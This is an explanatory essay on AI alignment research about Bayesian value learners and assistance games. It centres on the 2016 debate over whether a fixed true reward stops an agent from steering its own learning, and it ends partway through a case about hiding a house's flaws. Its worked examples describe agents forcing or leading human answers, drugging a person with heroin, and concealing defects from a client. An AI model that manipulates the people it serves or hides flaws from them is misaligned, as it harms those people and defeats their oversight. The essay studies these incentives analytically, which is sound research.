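# Does a fixed true reward stop a Bayesian value learner from steering its own learning?

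## 2011 to 2016: agents that learn what to value while they act

A Bayesian value learner is an artificial agent that starts without a settled goal and treats human behavior as evidence about what a person wants. It assigns a probability to each possible answer, updates those probabilities as evidence comes in, and acts on its best estimate in the meantime. AI safety researchers proposed this design because people find it hard to specify a goal correctly. But an agent that acts while it learns can affect what it learns, and some conclusions are easier to satisfy than others. Whether the agent has a reason to steer its learning toward an easy conclusion depends first on whether the right answer exists before the agent acts.

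### The basic terms

Suppose a kitchen robot makes a morning drink for a woman named Ana. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each course of events according to how good it is. Ana's might assign 1 to a morning with coffee and 0 to a morning with tea, or the reverse. Her actual reward function is her *true reward*, usually written θ. It is *latent*, meaning the robot cannot observe it and can only infer it from its effects. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does after each possible history, such as "serve coffee unless Ana chose tea on the last two mornings".

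Before the first morning the robot gives coffee and tea a probability of 0.5 each. These starting probabilities are its *prior*. Ana then picks coffee from a menu. To learn anything from her choice the robot needs a *human model*, an assumption about how a person with a given true reward behaves. Suppose that under this model a coffee lover picks coffee on 90% of mornings, and a tea lover, half asleep, picks it on 10%. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the observed choice and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

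P(coffee lover | picked coffee) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The result is the *posterior*. A second coffee raises it to about 0.99. If the two figures in the model had been 60% and 40%, the posterior after the same first choice would have been 0.6. How much the robot learns from Ana's behavior therefore depends on the human model as well as on Ana.

### From writing the goal down to learning it

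The case for having agents learn a reward starts from the failures of hand-written rewards. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) recalled a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. A better optimiser makes this problem worse. Hadfield-Menell (2021) pointed out in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that a more capable system is more effective at exploiting the gap between the stated objective and the intended one.

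Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that holds a probability distribution over many utility functions (here, another name for reward functions) where earlier designs had one. The online essay *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the idea with a drone that delivers sandwiches. The right destination depends on whether the customer is at home or at work, so the drone should change what it aims for when it finds out where the customer is. To choose an action, Dewey's agent runs through every possible future history h. It weights each one by how probable the action makes it, and it values each one by the utility functions u that would count as correct if that history came about:

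value of action a = Σ_h P(h | a) · Σ_u P(u | h) · u(h)

The formula does not specify where P(u | h) comes from, but whether the agent can gain by steering its own learning depends on that term.

An agent that can predict the answers to its questions can choose its future values by choosing what to ask, and it will choose according to its current values. Armstrong (2015) named this problem *motivated value selection* in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. He listed subtle ways an agent could influence the answers, such as choosing whom to ask, waiting until the respondent is tired, wording the question ambiguously, or leading up to it with a well-chosen hypothetical. He also listed more extreme methods, including threats, bribes, and taking over the communication channel so that the agent can feed itself the answers.

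His worked example borrows from an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes baked and one that counts deaths caused. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask which function is correct. In the naive version, the agent rates its later behavior by its present, half-and-half values. If it asks, it is equally likely to hear "cake" and bake one cake, worth 0.5, or hear "death" and cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. If it does not ask, it causes three deaths, worth 1.5, so it does not ask. Rating each future by the values the agent will hold in it fixes this. After asking, one cake is worth 1 and three deaths are worth 3, so asking is worth 2 on average. Not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent asks.

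The repair does not solve a harder version of the problem. Suppose the agent has worked out from earlier evidence that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay at half and half, and causing three deaths is still worth 1.5, so it avoids the question. If the agent can instead bake three cakes or cause one death, not asking is worth 1.5 and asking is worth 3. It would then give up anything worth less than 1.5 to get someone to say "cake". In both cases, the agent is certain of the answer but still gives each set of values a probability of 0.5 until it hears it. Ordinary beliefs work differently, because a person who is certain that tomorrow's letter will prove a fact already believes that fact.

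Armstrong turned this observation into a requirement he called *conservation of expected ethics*. For every utility function and every action, the probability that the agent expects to assign to that function after the action must equal the probability it assigns now. He then found that an agent can meet this requirement and still have a reason to avoid information. Suppose the agent knows that it can make three of one product but only one of the other, without knowing which is which, and a reliable source offers to tell it that the moral product is the hard one to make. Listening would leave the probabilities for cake and death at 0.5 each, so the requirement holds, but it would lower the agent's expected utility from 1.5 to 1. Armstrong therefore required the same equality to hold conditional on every fact, including facts such as "cake is the hard one".

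He did not show how to build an agent that meets the stronger condition, and he suspected the condition might be too strong to be useful. He proposed instead an agent that receives a compensating reward whenever its utility function changes, so that it gains nothing by blocking the change or by causing it. But this agent will sacrifice anything it may come to value later for a tiny gain in what it values now.

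### Two designs that look alike

A value learner can be designed so that a rule turns its history into a reward, making the goal whatever the person says, or so that the history is only evidence about a reward the person already has. *Reward function learning* (Armstrong, 2018) gives a small example of each. A household robot can cook two pizzas or wash up a mud splatter, and it starts out undecided between a reward for cooking and a reward for washing. In the version with a rule, two levers in two rooms set the reward, and the robot can reach both. Cooking the pizzas earns 1 under the cooking reward, and each turn of activity subtracts 0.05 under either reward. The robot's best plan is to cook, walk to the cooking lever, push it and stop, for a total of 0.8. Cooking and then stopping at once would earn 0.95 under the cooking reward, but with the levers untouched the robot gives that reward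 only half weight, so the plan scores 0.45. The robot therefore goes to the lever only to make the cooking it has already done count in full.

In a variant without the levers, the robot's owner is in one of those rooms. The owner already wants one of the two chores done, but the robot does not know which. Its best plan is to visit the owner, listen, and do that chore. Both robots start at 0.5 and can become certain by entering a room, but in this variant the owner's wish existed before the robot moved.

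In Ana's kitchen, the rule "coffee is the goal if Ana says coffee" gives the robot a reason to ask a leading question. It can hold up a full pot and ask "coffee, as usual?", and if Ana mumbles yes, coffee becomes the right drink by definition. If a true reward θ already exists, her answer is only evidence about it, and weak evidence if the human model includes the fact that sleepy people agree to things. P(u | h) then follows from a prior over θ and the human model, so the designer can no longer set it at will. *Steering* means choosing an action for its effect on which reward the learner will conclude is the true one. In 2016, researchers began to argue over whether a fixed θ removes every motive for steering.

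### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized the second design as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. The broader term is now *assistance games*, and Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as their simplest base case in an interview on the podcast AXRP. The older field of inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior, assuming that the behavior is optimal or nearly so. A robot that infers Ana's reward function by watching her morning and then adopts it as its own ends up trying to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is Ana's reward throughout, and only its knowledge of that reward grows.

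The game has a human H, a robot R and these parts:

- a set S of world states;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, with a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) for each;
- a joint prior P₀(s₀, θ) over the starting state and the reward parameter;
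- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The starting state and θ are drawn together from P₀ before the first move. Both players know P₀, but only the human observes θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward. The robot's policy can depend only on the states and actions so far, while the human's can also depend on θ. The best pair of policies maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ)]. The transition rule changes s but not θ, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a static parameter. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still uses nearly the same setup, except that the human and robot take turns.

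General algorithms for cooperative games in which two players hold different information take doubly exponential time. CIRL avoids the worst of this difficulty because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the game to a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state and must act on its beliefs about it. The single agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see, so it does not see θ. At each step the coordinator chooses an action for the robot and gives the human a table listing an action for each possible reward, such as one for coffee and another for tea. The human takes the action listed for her own reward, and the coordinator observes it and updates its belief about θ.

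The hidden state of this problem is the pair (s, θ), so a kitchen with 100 states and two possible rewards yields 200 hidden states. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ. The reduction is computationally demanding because of the number of tables assigning a human action to each possible reward. With three actions and ten rewards, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, tables to consider at every step. Hadfield-Menell later showed how to use the problem's structure to solve it in roughly the time needed for an ordinary POMDP of similar size.

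The coordinator updates using the calculation from Ana's first morning, with the human's table replacing the human model. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* stresses, the update depends on the human's entire policy, not just the action she took, because the robot has to know what she would have done with a different θ. The reduction assumes that the human follows her table. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that nobody can program people this way, so a real robot has to work from a guess about the human's policy.

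### Why the human teaches and the robot learns

Teaching and learning both arise from the shared reward, though the game rewards neither directly. One example shows this with paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human moves first and can make two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

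A human with θ = 0.49 who was working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that interprets her choice as if she were working alone will respond to two staples with 90 more, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains about 4 overall. In the equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, although alone she would do so only at exactly 0.5. A robot that assumes its teacher is acting only for herself will therefore misread a teacher who takes the robot's response into account.

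If the robot knows only that every θ is equally likely, its best choice is 50 of each, worth 50. If it knew θ exactly, it could expect about 67.8. The difference, about 17.8, is the value of complete information to the robot, so it has a reason to seek that information even though its reward has no term for learning.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used simulations to test how the choice of demonstration affects what the robot learns. A demonstrator steered a robot around a grid, and the robot inferred a reward from the path and then acted alone from a random starting point. An "expert" demonstrator went straight to the best square and stayed there, while an "instructive" one also visited the other good area so that the robot would learn about both. According to Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, over 500 randomly drawn rewards with three features, the reward the robot lost through its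 errors averaged 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after instructive ones. With ten features, the averages were 16.1 and 4.3. Both demonstrators were algorithms, so the result shows how much good teaching helps but not how well people teach.

Researchers are still studying how well two separate learners can do without a coordinator. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a repeated game in which the human observes a latent state and the assistant observes only the human's actions. They gave algorithms that approach a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the reward of the best joint policy in hindsight, and proved that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

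### Direction, information and the person

A robot with a reason to learn may still learn in ways that Ana dislikes, and the word "manipulation" covers several of them. One is steering, where the robot pushes its own belief toward a particular conclusion. Suppose, as a pure case, that the robot asks its leading question because it expects Ana to say yes whatever she prefers, and its learning rule treats a yes as proof that she wants coffee. Before asking, it can predict that its belief in coffee will rise from 0.5 to 1, even though it will learn nothing about Ana from her answer.

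Suppose instead that the robot goes through her old café receipts. It expects to become nearly certain which drink she prefers, but it can't predict which one. Half the time its belief will go to about 1 and half the time to about 0, so the average stays at 0.5. The search gives the robot more information without favoring either drink, though Ana may still resent it as an intrusion.

The robot could also serve strong coffee every morning for a month, until Ana, who used to prefer tea, can no longer start the day without it. If the robot then concludes that she wants coffee, its evidence is sound and its belief is accurate, because Ana's preference has changed.

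In the discussion under *Reward function learning*, Armstrong observed that when an AI asks people about their preferences, the AI learns something, the people learn something about themselves, and they form new preferences, all at once. He thought that nobody could separate these effects cleanly, and that no clear concept distinguishes manipulating people from helping them work out what they want. A commenter disagreed about how much this matters, arguing that the learner could act on its current best guess and stay open to later changes without forecasting them. The 2016 assistance game does not cover this dispute because it cannot represent new preferences. It can represent a leading question or a search through receipts, since both affect the robot's beliefs. But a month of strong coffee changes only the state s, because the game assumes that Ana's preference for tea stays fixed.

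## 2016: the argument that the motive disappears, and the dispute over it

If nothing the robot does can change Ana's true reward, the robot should gain nothing by steering its belief about that reward in a convenient direction. Both sides of the 2016 dispute accepted some version of this argument, but they disagreed about which agents it covers and how much it protects the person.

### Why steering gains nothing

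Let π be the robot's policy. In an assistance game the true reward θ exists before the first move. The robot can therefore value π by taking each possible θ in turn, working out how well π would do if θ were Ana's reward, and averaging the results:

V(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) · E[R | θ, π]

P(θ) is the prior, and E[R | θ, π] is the expected total reward from following π if θ is true. The policy appears only in the second term. A better policy earns more under some possible rewards, but no policy can move weight from a reward that is hard to satisfy to one that is easy.

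This formula contains no later beliefs, although the robot learns as it goes along. Dewey's agent, by contrast, rates each possible history h by the rewards it will believe in once h has happened. When θ is fixed, both methods give the same total, because of an identity that follows from Bayes' rule:

P(h | π) · P(θ | h, π) = P(θ) · P(h | θ, π)

Both sides equal the probability that θ is true and h happens. The left side is the robot's forecast probability of h times the posterior it would then hold on θ. The right side is the prior on θ times the probability of h under θ. Multiplying both sides by the reward that θ assigns to h, then summing over every h and θ, shows that Dewey's way of scoring is equal to the formula for V(π).

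Summing the identity over h alone gives a result about beliefs:

Σ_h P(h | π) · P(θ | h, π) = P(θ)

Whatever policy the robot follows, its posterior, averaged over everything that might happen, equals its prior. This is why the search through Ana's café receipts could not, on average, favor either drink. Armstrong derived the equality for ordinary evidence in 2015 before he required it of beliefs about values. He compared it to philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which holds roughly that people who know their future probabilities should adopt them now.

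The derivation needs two conditions. One is that θ is not *causally downstream* of the robot, meaning that the robot's actions cannot change it. (Later work calls a learning process *uninfluenceable* if its answer depends only on facts the agent cannot alter.) Without this condition, P(θ) would become P(θ | π), and the policy could shift the weights. In the most trivial violation, given in *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, an agent chooses once between two actions, and its choice determines which reward counts as correct.

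Work on assistance games still assumes this condition. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards, far more than the ten or so in earlier experiments, but the game still draws one of them from a predefined distribution at the start. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the human's preference differ from round to round, as long as the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. Ana can want coffee on weekdays and tea on Sundays without weakening the argument, provided the robot cannot change the schedule. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that if preferences can respond to earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits on how well an assistant can learn to help.

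The other condition is that the robot uses the same model to predict Ana's behavior and to interpret it. In the identity, P(h | π) is the robot's forecast of what will happen, including what Ana will do, and P(θ | h, π) is what it would conclude about θ from her behavior. Their product reduces to prior times likelihood only if both come from the same joint distribution. If the robot uses different models for the two, the average weight on θ can depend on π even though θ never changes.

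This single model does not have to be correct. If it is wrong, someone who knows Ana better may be able to predict which way the robot's belief will shift. But the robot plans with its own forecasts, and under those its expected posterior still equals its prior.

### The same question asked by two learners

Suppose Ana's true reward is either A or B, and the robot gives each a probability of 0.5. Pursuing A yields 10 if A is true, pursuing B yields 1 if B is true, and pursuing the wrong one yields 0. If the robot learns nothing more, its best choice is to pursue A, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5, compared with 0.5 for B.

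An honest question reveals the truth, so half the time the robot hears "A" and earns 10, and half the time it hears "B" and earns 1. Its expected reward after asking is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, and it should give up as much as 0.5 of reward to ask. This is an instance of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967: free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who will respond to it rationally. Standard proofs assume that the person's utility function stays the same and that her actions do not affect the facts she is unsure of. The assistance game makes much the same assumptions.

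Now suppose the robot can force Ana to answer "A", and its human model includes the effect of the force. She then says "A" with probability 1 whichever reward she has, so the posterior is (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5, and the robot learns nothing. Its best choice is still to pursue A, worth 5, but it loses the 0.5 that asking without force would have added.

If the learner instead takes Ana's answer as the definition of its goal, forcing the answer "A" makes A the correct reward, and pursuing A yields 10. Asking honestly is still worth 5.5, so the learner would give up anything worth less than 4.5 to force the answer.

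A leading question is a case between asking honestly and forcing the answer. Suppose that everyone with reward A answers "A" to it, and so do 60% of people with reward B. The learner with a fixed true reward earns 10 in the half of cases where A is true and 1 in the 20% of cases where B is true and Ana says so, for an average of 5.2. The other learner gets the answer "A" 80% of the time and counts 10 each time. It counts 1 for each "B", for an average of 8.2.

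| What the robot does | Value if the true reward is already fixed | Value if the answer defines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Asks honestly | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Asks a leading question | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| Forces the answer "A" | 5 | 10 |

The more a question pushes Ana toward "A", the less useful it is to the learner with a fixed true reward, because the push makes her answer less informative.

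That learner still favors the larger payoff when it has to guess. It will pursue A whenever the probability of A is above 1/11, or about 9%, even when B is far more likely to be what Ana wants. The robot is betting rather than steering, because it has done nothing to change its own belief. But its choice depends on the scale used to compare A with B, which Ana's behavior may not reveal.

### Armstrong's charge and Christiano's reply

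The dispute began in September 2016 with an online post, *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016). Armstrong called inverse reinforcement learning and its cooperative version very good ideas, but argued that they do not escape the problems of other learning approaches. The assistance game describes the human as little more than an agent who knows the reward function. Armstrong thought this left the human model underspecified, and that an agent maximising the reward it learns would exploit the gap. If the robot models the human as perfectly rational and can also predict and manipulate her, it can force her to confirm, in words or actions, that a particularly easy reward to maximise is the correct one. Giving the robot many human models would not help, he argued, because it would manipulate how it updates among them.

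Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in the comments whether Armstrong had ever seen an implementation that would behave this way. He thought it would be a stretch to write one. He also mentioned two ways to get such an agent to reason sensibly about its future learning, which an essay on the website Arbital explains using the example of a delivery robot.

That robot gives a 60% probability to the user wanting a parcel at home and 40% to the office. If it maximises the most likely reward, it will take an inefficient detour around the restaurant where the user is having lunch, in case she redirects it to the office, just as the naive agent in Armstrong's cake-or-death example avoids asking. One repair is to have the robot learn what users think of such detours. The other is to keep the definition of its goal fixed and treat what the user values as an ordinary empirical question,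 to be answered using all the evidence the robot will ever see. Under this second repair, if a correct delivery earns a reward of 1, going home without asking is worth 0.6 and asking first is worth 1. The essay cautions that the second repair is relatively easy in simple domains but more complicated when the robot cannot compute the posterior. The identity behind the protection also assumes exact Bayesian updating.

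Armstrong answered that this solves only the naive version of his cake-or-death problem. Suppose a trip to the office uses more energy than a trip home, and the rule for the robot's goal is "home is correct if the human says home when asked". The robot would then force the human to say "home" if it could.

Christiano objected to that rule. He argued that spelling out exactly what counts as saying "home" and making it the goal would be an odd way to build a value learner. It would be much more natural to model the human's words as effects of latent preferences that are fixed before the agent's first action. Learning is then unbiased in the sense that no sequence of actions changes the expected posterior. Armstrong agreed that such a structure would work, but said it was hard to get and that most value-learning proposals lacked it.

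He added that an unchanged average is not enough by itself, using an example from Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher in the discussion, in which an AI forces the human to answer at random. In the A and B example, a learner that takes the answer as its goal could let a coin decide what Ana says. The probability of A would be 0.5 before the toss and 0.5 on average afterwards, even though the result would have nothing to do with what Ana wants. The toss would also score 5.5, the same as an honest question, so the learner would choose the coin if asking honestly reduced its score at all.

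A latent θ avoids this problem because the prior connects θ with everything else the robot is unsure of. If Ana's true reward is B, an honest question leads the robot to B, but the robot's model correctly treats a coin toss as unrelated to B, so the toss is worth only 5. For facts the robot cannot influence, one joint prior over those facts and a fixed θ also automatically meets Armstrong's stronger, conditional requirement of 2015.

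Christiano considered a designer who mistakenly assumes that people are perfectly reliable, so that anyone who says they like death really does. He argued that an AI that could easily make someone say this would update on the words only if it did not recognize its influence on them, in which case it would have no reason to exert that influence. He could not find an agent that would deliberately elicit the words and then update on them: "I literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior." He allowed two exceptions. The designer could specify directly how the AI should update on what it observes, without modeling how preferences produce observations, or could make the preferences causally downstream of the AI.

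The A and B example supports his argument. A robot that believes Ana's answers are always truthful, even under force, expects her to say "A" only half the time when it forces her to. It values forcing at 5.5, the same as asking honestly, so it sees no gain in steering. But the wrong model also removes a reason not to steer. A robot with a correct model knows that forcing is worth 0.5 less than asking, while this one is indifferent and would force Ana if that were slightly easier. It would then be certain of A but wrong half the time.

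### Heroin with one model and with two

Taylor made a similar reply with numbers. She understood cooperative inverse reinforcement learning to treat the true reward as a historical fact. She agreed that if an AI had already manipulated someone into liking heroin, it would then confirm that the person wanted heroin. But she argued that the AI would not predict this in advance, and so would not give the person the drug to bring it about.

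In her example, the AI assigns a 40% probability to the person liking heroin. The person's utility is +5 if they receive it and like it, −5 if they receive it and dislike it, and 0 if they don't receive it. Whether or not the AI gives them the drug, the person then reports whether they like it, and the AI's model assumes that the report is correct 80% of the time.

Giving the drug is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1. Withholding it is worth 0 and yields equally good information, so the AI withholds it.

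Scoring by later beliefs gives the same answer. The AI expects to hear "I like it" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. That report would raise its belief that the person likes heroin to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.727, and it would then value the drug at 5 × 0.727 − 5 × 0.273, or about 2.27. The opposite report, which it expects with probability 0.56, would lower that belief to about 0.143 and the drug's value to about −3.57. The average is 0.44 × 2.27 + 0.56 × (−3.57), or −1.

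The result depends on the 44% forecast. In reality, someone who has just received heroin might be nearly certain to ask for more, and an AI that knew this would make a different forecast. Taylor therefore tried to reconstruct the agent Armstrong had in mind by giving it two models. A predictive model P forecasts what the person will actually do. A second model, Q, contains the prior over utilities and the assumption of 80% accuracy, and the AI uses it only to interpret what the person does. The AI scores an action a by forecasting the person's response r with P and valuing the outcome with the posterior from Q:

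score(a) = Σ_r P(r | a) · Σ_U Q(U | r, a) · U(outcome)

Suppose that under P, a person given heroin is certain to say they like it. Under Q, that statement is still 80% accurate evidence, so the posterior is 0.727 and the score is 2.27. Withholding the drug scores 0, so the AI gives it. The AI can foresee that this will raise its belief from 0.4 to 0.727, which no agent with a single model could foresee. With these numbers, the drug scores above 0 as long as the probability of "I like it" under P is above 11/18, or about 61%.

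Taylor called this model strange and inconsistent with the literature on inverse reinforcement learning, and said she knew of nobody who had proposed it as a good way to learn human values. Christiano also found it odd to use separate models. He asked why the AI shouldn't also plan with Q if Q can predict behavior. If Q is a bad model, he argued, the AI will do badly anyway, and adding P did not look promising to him.

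These objections concern the architecture as a design choice and do not affect the calculation. A designer could end up with two models by attaching an accurate predictor of behavior to a cruder method of inferring preferences. The true reward would still be a fixed fact about the person, and the AI would still have a reason to steer its own learning. Taylor's reconstruction shows that a fixed true reward removes the motive only if the single-model condition also holds.

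### A fixed liking for heroin if forced

Armstrong denied that Taylor's reconstruction was his model. In his version, Q contains the simple assumption that the human always takes the optimal action. P predicts that a person will seek more heroin if given it and will not seek it otherwise. This prediction seems inconsistent with Q if the only possible rewards are liking heroin and disliking it, but Armstrong allowed others. The person may have a fixed reward under which heroin is good if the AI forces it on them and bad if it does not. Or the reward could depend on some unrelated event that happens only when the AI forces the drug on them. A perfectly rational person with either reward would behave exactly as P predicts.

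Armstrong had made the same point to Christiano using the example of a threat. If someone holds a gun to your head and orders you to say that you are as happy as possible, a sensible human model implies that you are lying, but Armstrong's version of a model that assumes you are rational implies that you like being threatened in this way.

After talking with Taylor, Armstrong developed the idea in *Heroin model*. The AI either forces heroin on a person or leaves them alone. The person then responds in one of five ways, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. The possible utilities include simple ones, such as a mild or strong dislike of heroin, and conditional ones, in which the person has one attitude to heroin if the AI forces it on them and another if it does not. The AI assumes the person is rational.

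At the start, the AI gives a probability of 0.45 to a mild dislike and 0.45 to a strong one. Forcing the drug on the person is then worth at most 0.45 × (−1) + 0.45 × (−2) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15, and leaving them alone is worth at least 1.15, so the AI leaves them alone.

In a second version, the AI learns how people behave before it decides. It finds out that a person forced to take heroin will desperately seek more, and that a person left alone will moderately avoid it. Both reactions are rational under only one utility in its set, in which the person strongly likes heroin if forced to take it and mildly dislikes it if not. Under this utility, forcing the drug is worth 2 and leaving the person alone is worth 1, so the AI forces the drug on the person.

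This agent satisfies the identity. Once it has learned how people react, it is certain of the conditional utility and stays certain whether or not it forces the drug. It is acting on a false conclusion about the person, not trying to change its own belief, so it is not steering. Armstrong attributed the error to the agent's model of the human, which leaves out the fact that the drug overwrites what the person wanted. A model that included this fact would predict that a person forced to take heroin will desperately seek more, whatever their original utility was, so the agent would learn nothing from the seeking.

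More data on behavior would not correct the mistake. Any behavior is rational under some sufficiently complicated utility function, so the AI can keep assuming rationality whatever it observes. In this example, better prediction makes the AI behave worse. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Mindermann and Armstrong, later showed that observing an agent's behavior cannot separate its reward from its degree of rationality, and that preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem.

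The argument depends heavily on the numbers 2 and 1, which a commenter on *Heroin model* challenged. The person never chooses whether the AI forces heroin, so subtracting 1,000 from the utility of everything that happens after forced heroin would leave the person's behavior unchanged. But the AI would now give up almost anything to avoid forcing the drug. The evidence fits both utility functions, so the AI's choice depends on its prior. The commenter suggested looking at what people do about events they can influence. If someone tries to cause or prevent an event, that shows which outcome they prefer. If they do neither, the natural assumption is that both outcomes are equally good, and the AI has no reason to interfere.

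Armstrong explained that he had started from a setup with reward signals, in which desperately seeking the drug counts as evidence of a high reward. The commenter asked why it should not equally be evidence that being without the drug is terrible, and Armstrong called this a good point. Another commenter described a drug whose only effect is to cure its own very bad withdrawal symptoms. Taking it once has no benefit, but someone already exposed to it would be rational to want more. That person would behave like the one in Armstrong's model, yet forcing the drug on them would only harm them.

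The same structure can also be harmless. One reader replaced the heroin with a single sock. A person looks for a second sock only if they already have one, so an AI that hands over the first sock both creates the want and makes it possible to satisfy. Few people would object to that, though behavior alone does not distinguish it from the heroin case.

### A reward fixed in theory and chosen in practice

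Armstrong later restated the objection in the notation of the assistance game. The robot can first manipulate the human with a trick, a drug, brain surgery or effective propaganda. If it does, she will behave from then on as if she had a different reward.

The A and B example can show what follows. Ana's true reward is B, worth 1 if the robot satisfies it, but after the manipulation she will act in every way like someone who wants A, worth 10. Let I equal 1 if the robot manipulates her on its first move and 0 if it doesn't. If π_A and π_B are the best policies for someone who wants A and someone who wants B, her overall policy is

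π_H = I · π_A + (1 − I) · π_B

In the original game no reward will generally fit this policy, because rewards there depend only on the current state and actions, while I depends on what the robot did at the start. But a designer may allow rewards that depend on the whole history. A *compound reward* then fits her behavior perfectly:

R_C = I · R_A + (1 − I) · R_B

A robot that assumes Ana is rational can conclude that R_C has been her true reward all along. R_C existed before the robot acted, and the robot cannot change it. The robot also uses the same model to predict and interpret Ana's behavior, so both conditions for the protection hold. But under R_C, manipulating Ana and then pursuing A is worth 10, while leaving her alone and pursuing B is worth 1, so the robot manipulates her.

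Armstrong had three objections to reading her behavior this way. The simplest is that it is false, since Ana's reward is B and not R_C. He also objected that the robot is choosing her reward in practice, even though in theory it only discovers it. Whether it manipulates her depends on whether it expects A or B to be easier to satisfy, which is the pressure that a fixed θ was supposed to remove. His remaining objection was that her behavior does not determine R_C. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, so her behavior is equally compatible with every reward of the form

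I · (a · R_A + b) + (1 − I) · (a′ · R_B + b′)

where a and a′ are any positive numbers and b and b′ are any numbers at all. If a, a′ and b′ keep their original values of 1, 1 and 0 but b is −20, manipulation is worth 10 − 20 = −10, and the robot leaves Ana alone.

Armstrong saw that this freedom might offer a way out, since a designer could choose the constants so that both branches have comparable value and the robot has no reason to prefer either. But the designer would first have to know which rewards are compound, and that can't be determined from the algebra alone. If R_D is the mirror image of R_C, equal to R_B after manipulation and R_A without it, then R_A = I · R_C + (1 − I) · R_D, so the ordinary reward is itself a compound of the two strange ones. Favoring simple rewards might help, but Armstrong was not confident, because a person under forced heroin looks roughly like an opioid-seeking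 device, which is much simpler to describe than an actual human.

He also considered letting Ana settle the matter with her first move, by telling the robot that she does not want it to manipulate her. This would show the robot how she compares the two branches, which it could not learn from her later behavior. But she would have to know that manipulation is possible and be able to communicate her preference in enough detail.

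Christiano and Taylor were right that an agent with a fixed true reward and a single model cannot expect to gain by pushing its own belief. Nobody in the exchange produced a counterexample, and the identity rules one out. Armstrong's original claim, that such an agent would force a convenient answer in order to believe it, therefore does not hold for this design. His later examples show that the agent can still drug or trick someone while believing that it is serving a reward that person always had. The examples do not show that the agent will generally choose whatever is easiest to satisfy, because that depends on constants that the person's behavior leaves open.

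The two sides disagreed less about the human model. In an initial comment on Armstrong's post, Taylor noted that even unlimited data might not identify the correct combination of reward and irrationality, since people who like apples behave the same way as people who irrationally act as if they do. Christiano doubted that anyone would manage to build an adequate single model. Another participant reported that Hadfield-Menell was already planning work on robots that consider hypotheses about a person's reward and psychology together.

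## 2016 to 2025: wrong models of the human

Any real robot assistant will have a partly wrong model of the person it serves. A wrong model can always lead the robot to a wrong conclusion, but it gives the robot a motive to steer its own learning only if the robot can foresee its effect on the person and then ignores that effect when it interprets what she does.

In the A and B example, the robot that took forced answers as truthful saw no gain in forcing Ana because it did not foresee how forcing would affect her. Suppose a designer now adds an accurate forecast that she will say "A" every time when forced, but the robot still interprets her words as truthful. The robot then values forcing at 10 and asking honestly at 5.5, so it would give up anything worth less than 4.5 to force her. These values are the same as for a learner that takes her answer as the definition of its goal, even though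 Ana's reward was fixed throughout this example.

### A house with hidden flaws

Participants in the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* discussed three cases with this structure when the assistance game was new. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held the series in Berkeley with Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute from May 27 to June 17, 2016. The participants accepted that the robot's belief still moves toward the correct reward if a person is noisily rational or slightly biased toward some actions. Their cases instead depend on the game's assumption that the person plays the optimal strategy for her true reward, which the robot keeps using even when its own model of the world shows that it is false. The robot in effect has the two models of Taylor's heroin example, an accurate one for forecasting and a crude one for interpreting.

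In the most alarming case, a robot builds a house, and the client either approves it or has it torn down. If the robot builds openly, the house is flawless 80% of the time. The robot can also hide any flaws, which always works. An openly built house is worth 10 if the client approves it, and any rejected house is worth 0. The robot does not know how the client feels about concealment. Under one possible reward, θ₀, an approved house with concealment is worth −100 because living in a flawed house is dangerous. Under the other, θ₁, the client thinks manipulation is wonderful, and the same house is worth +11.

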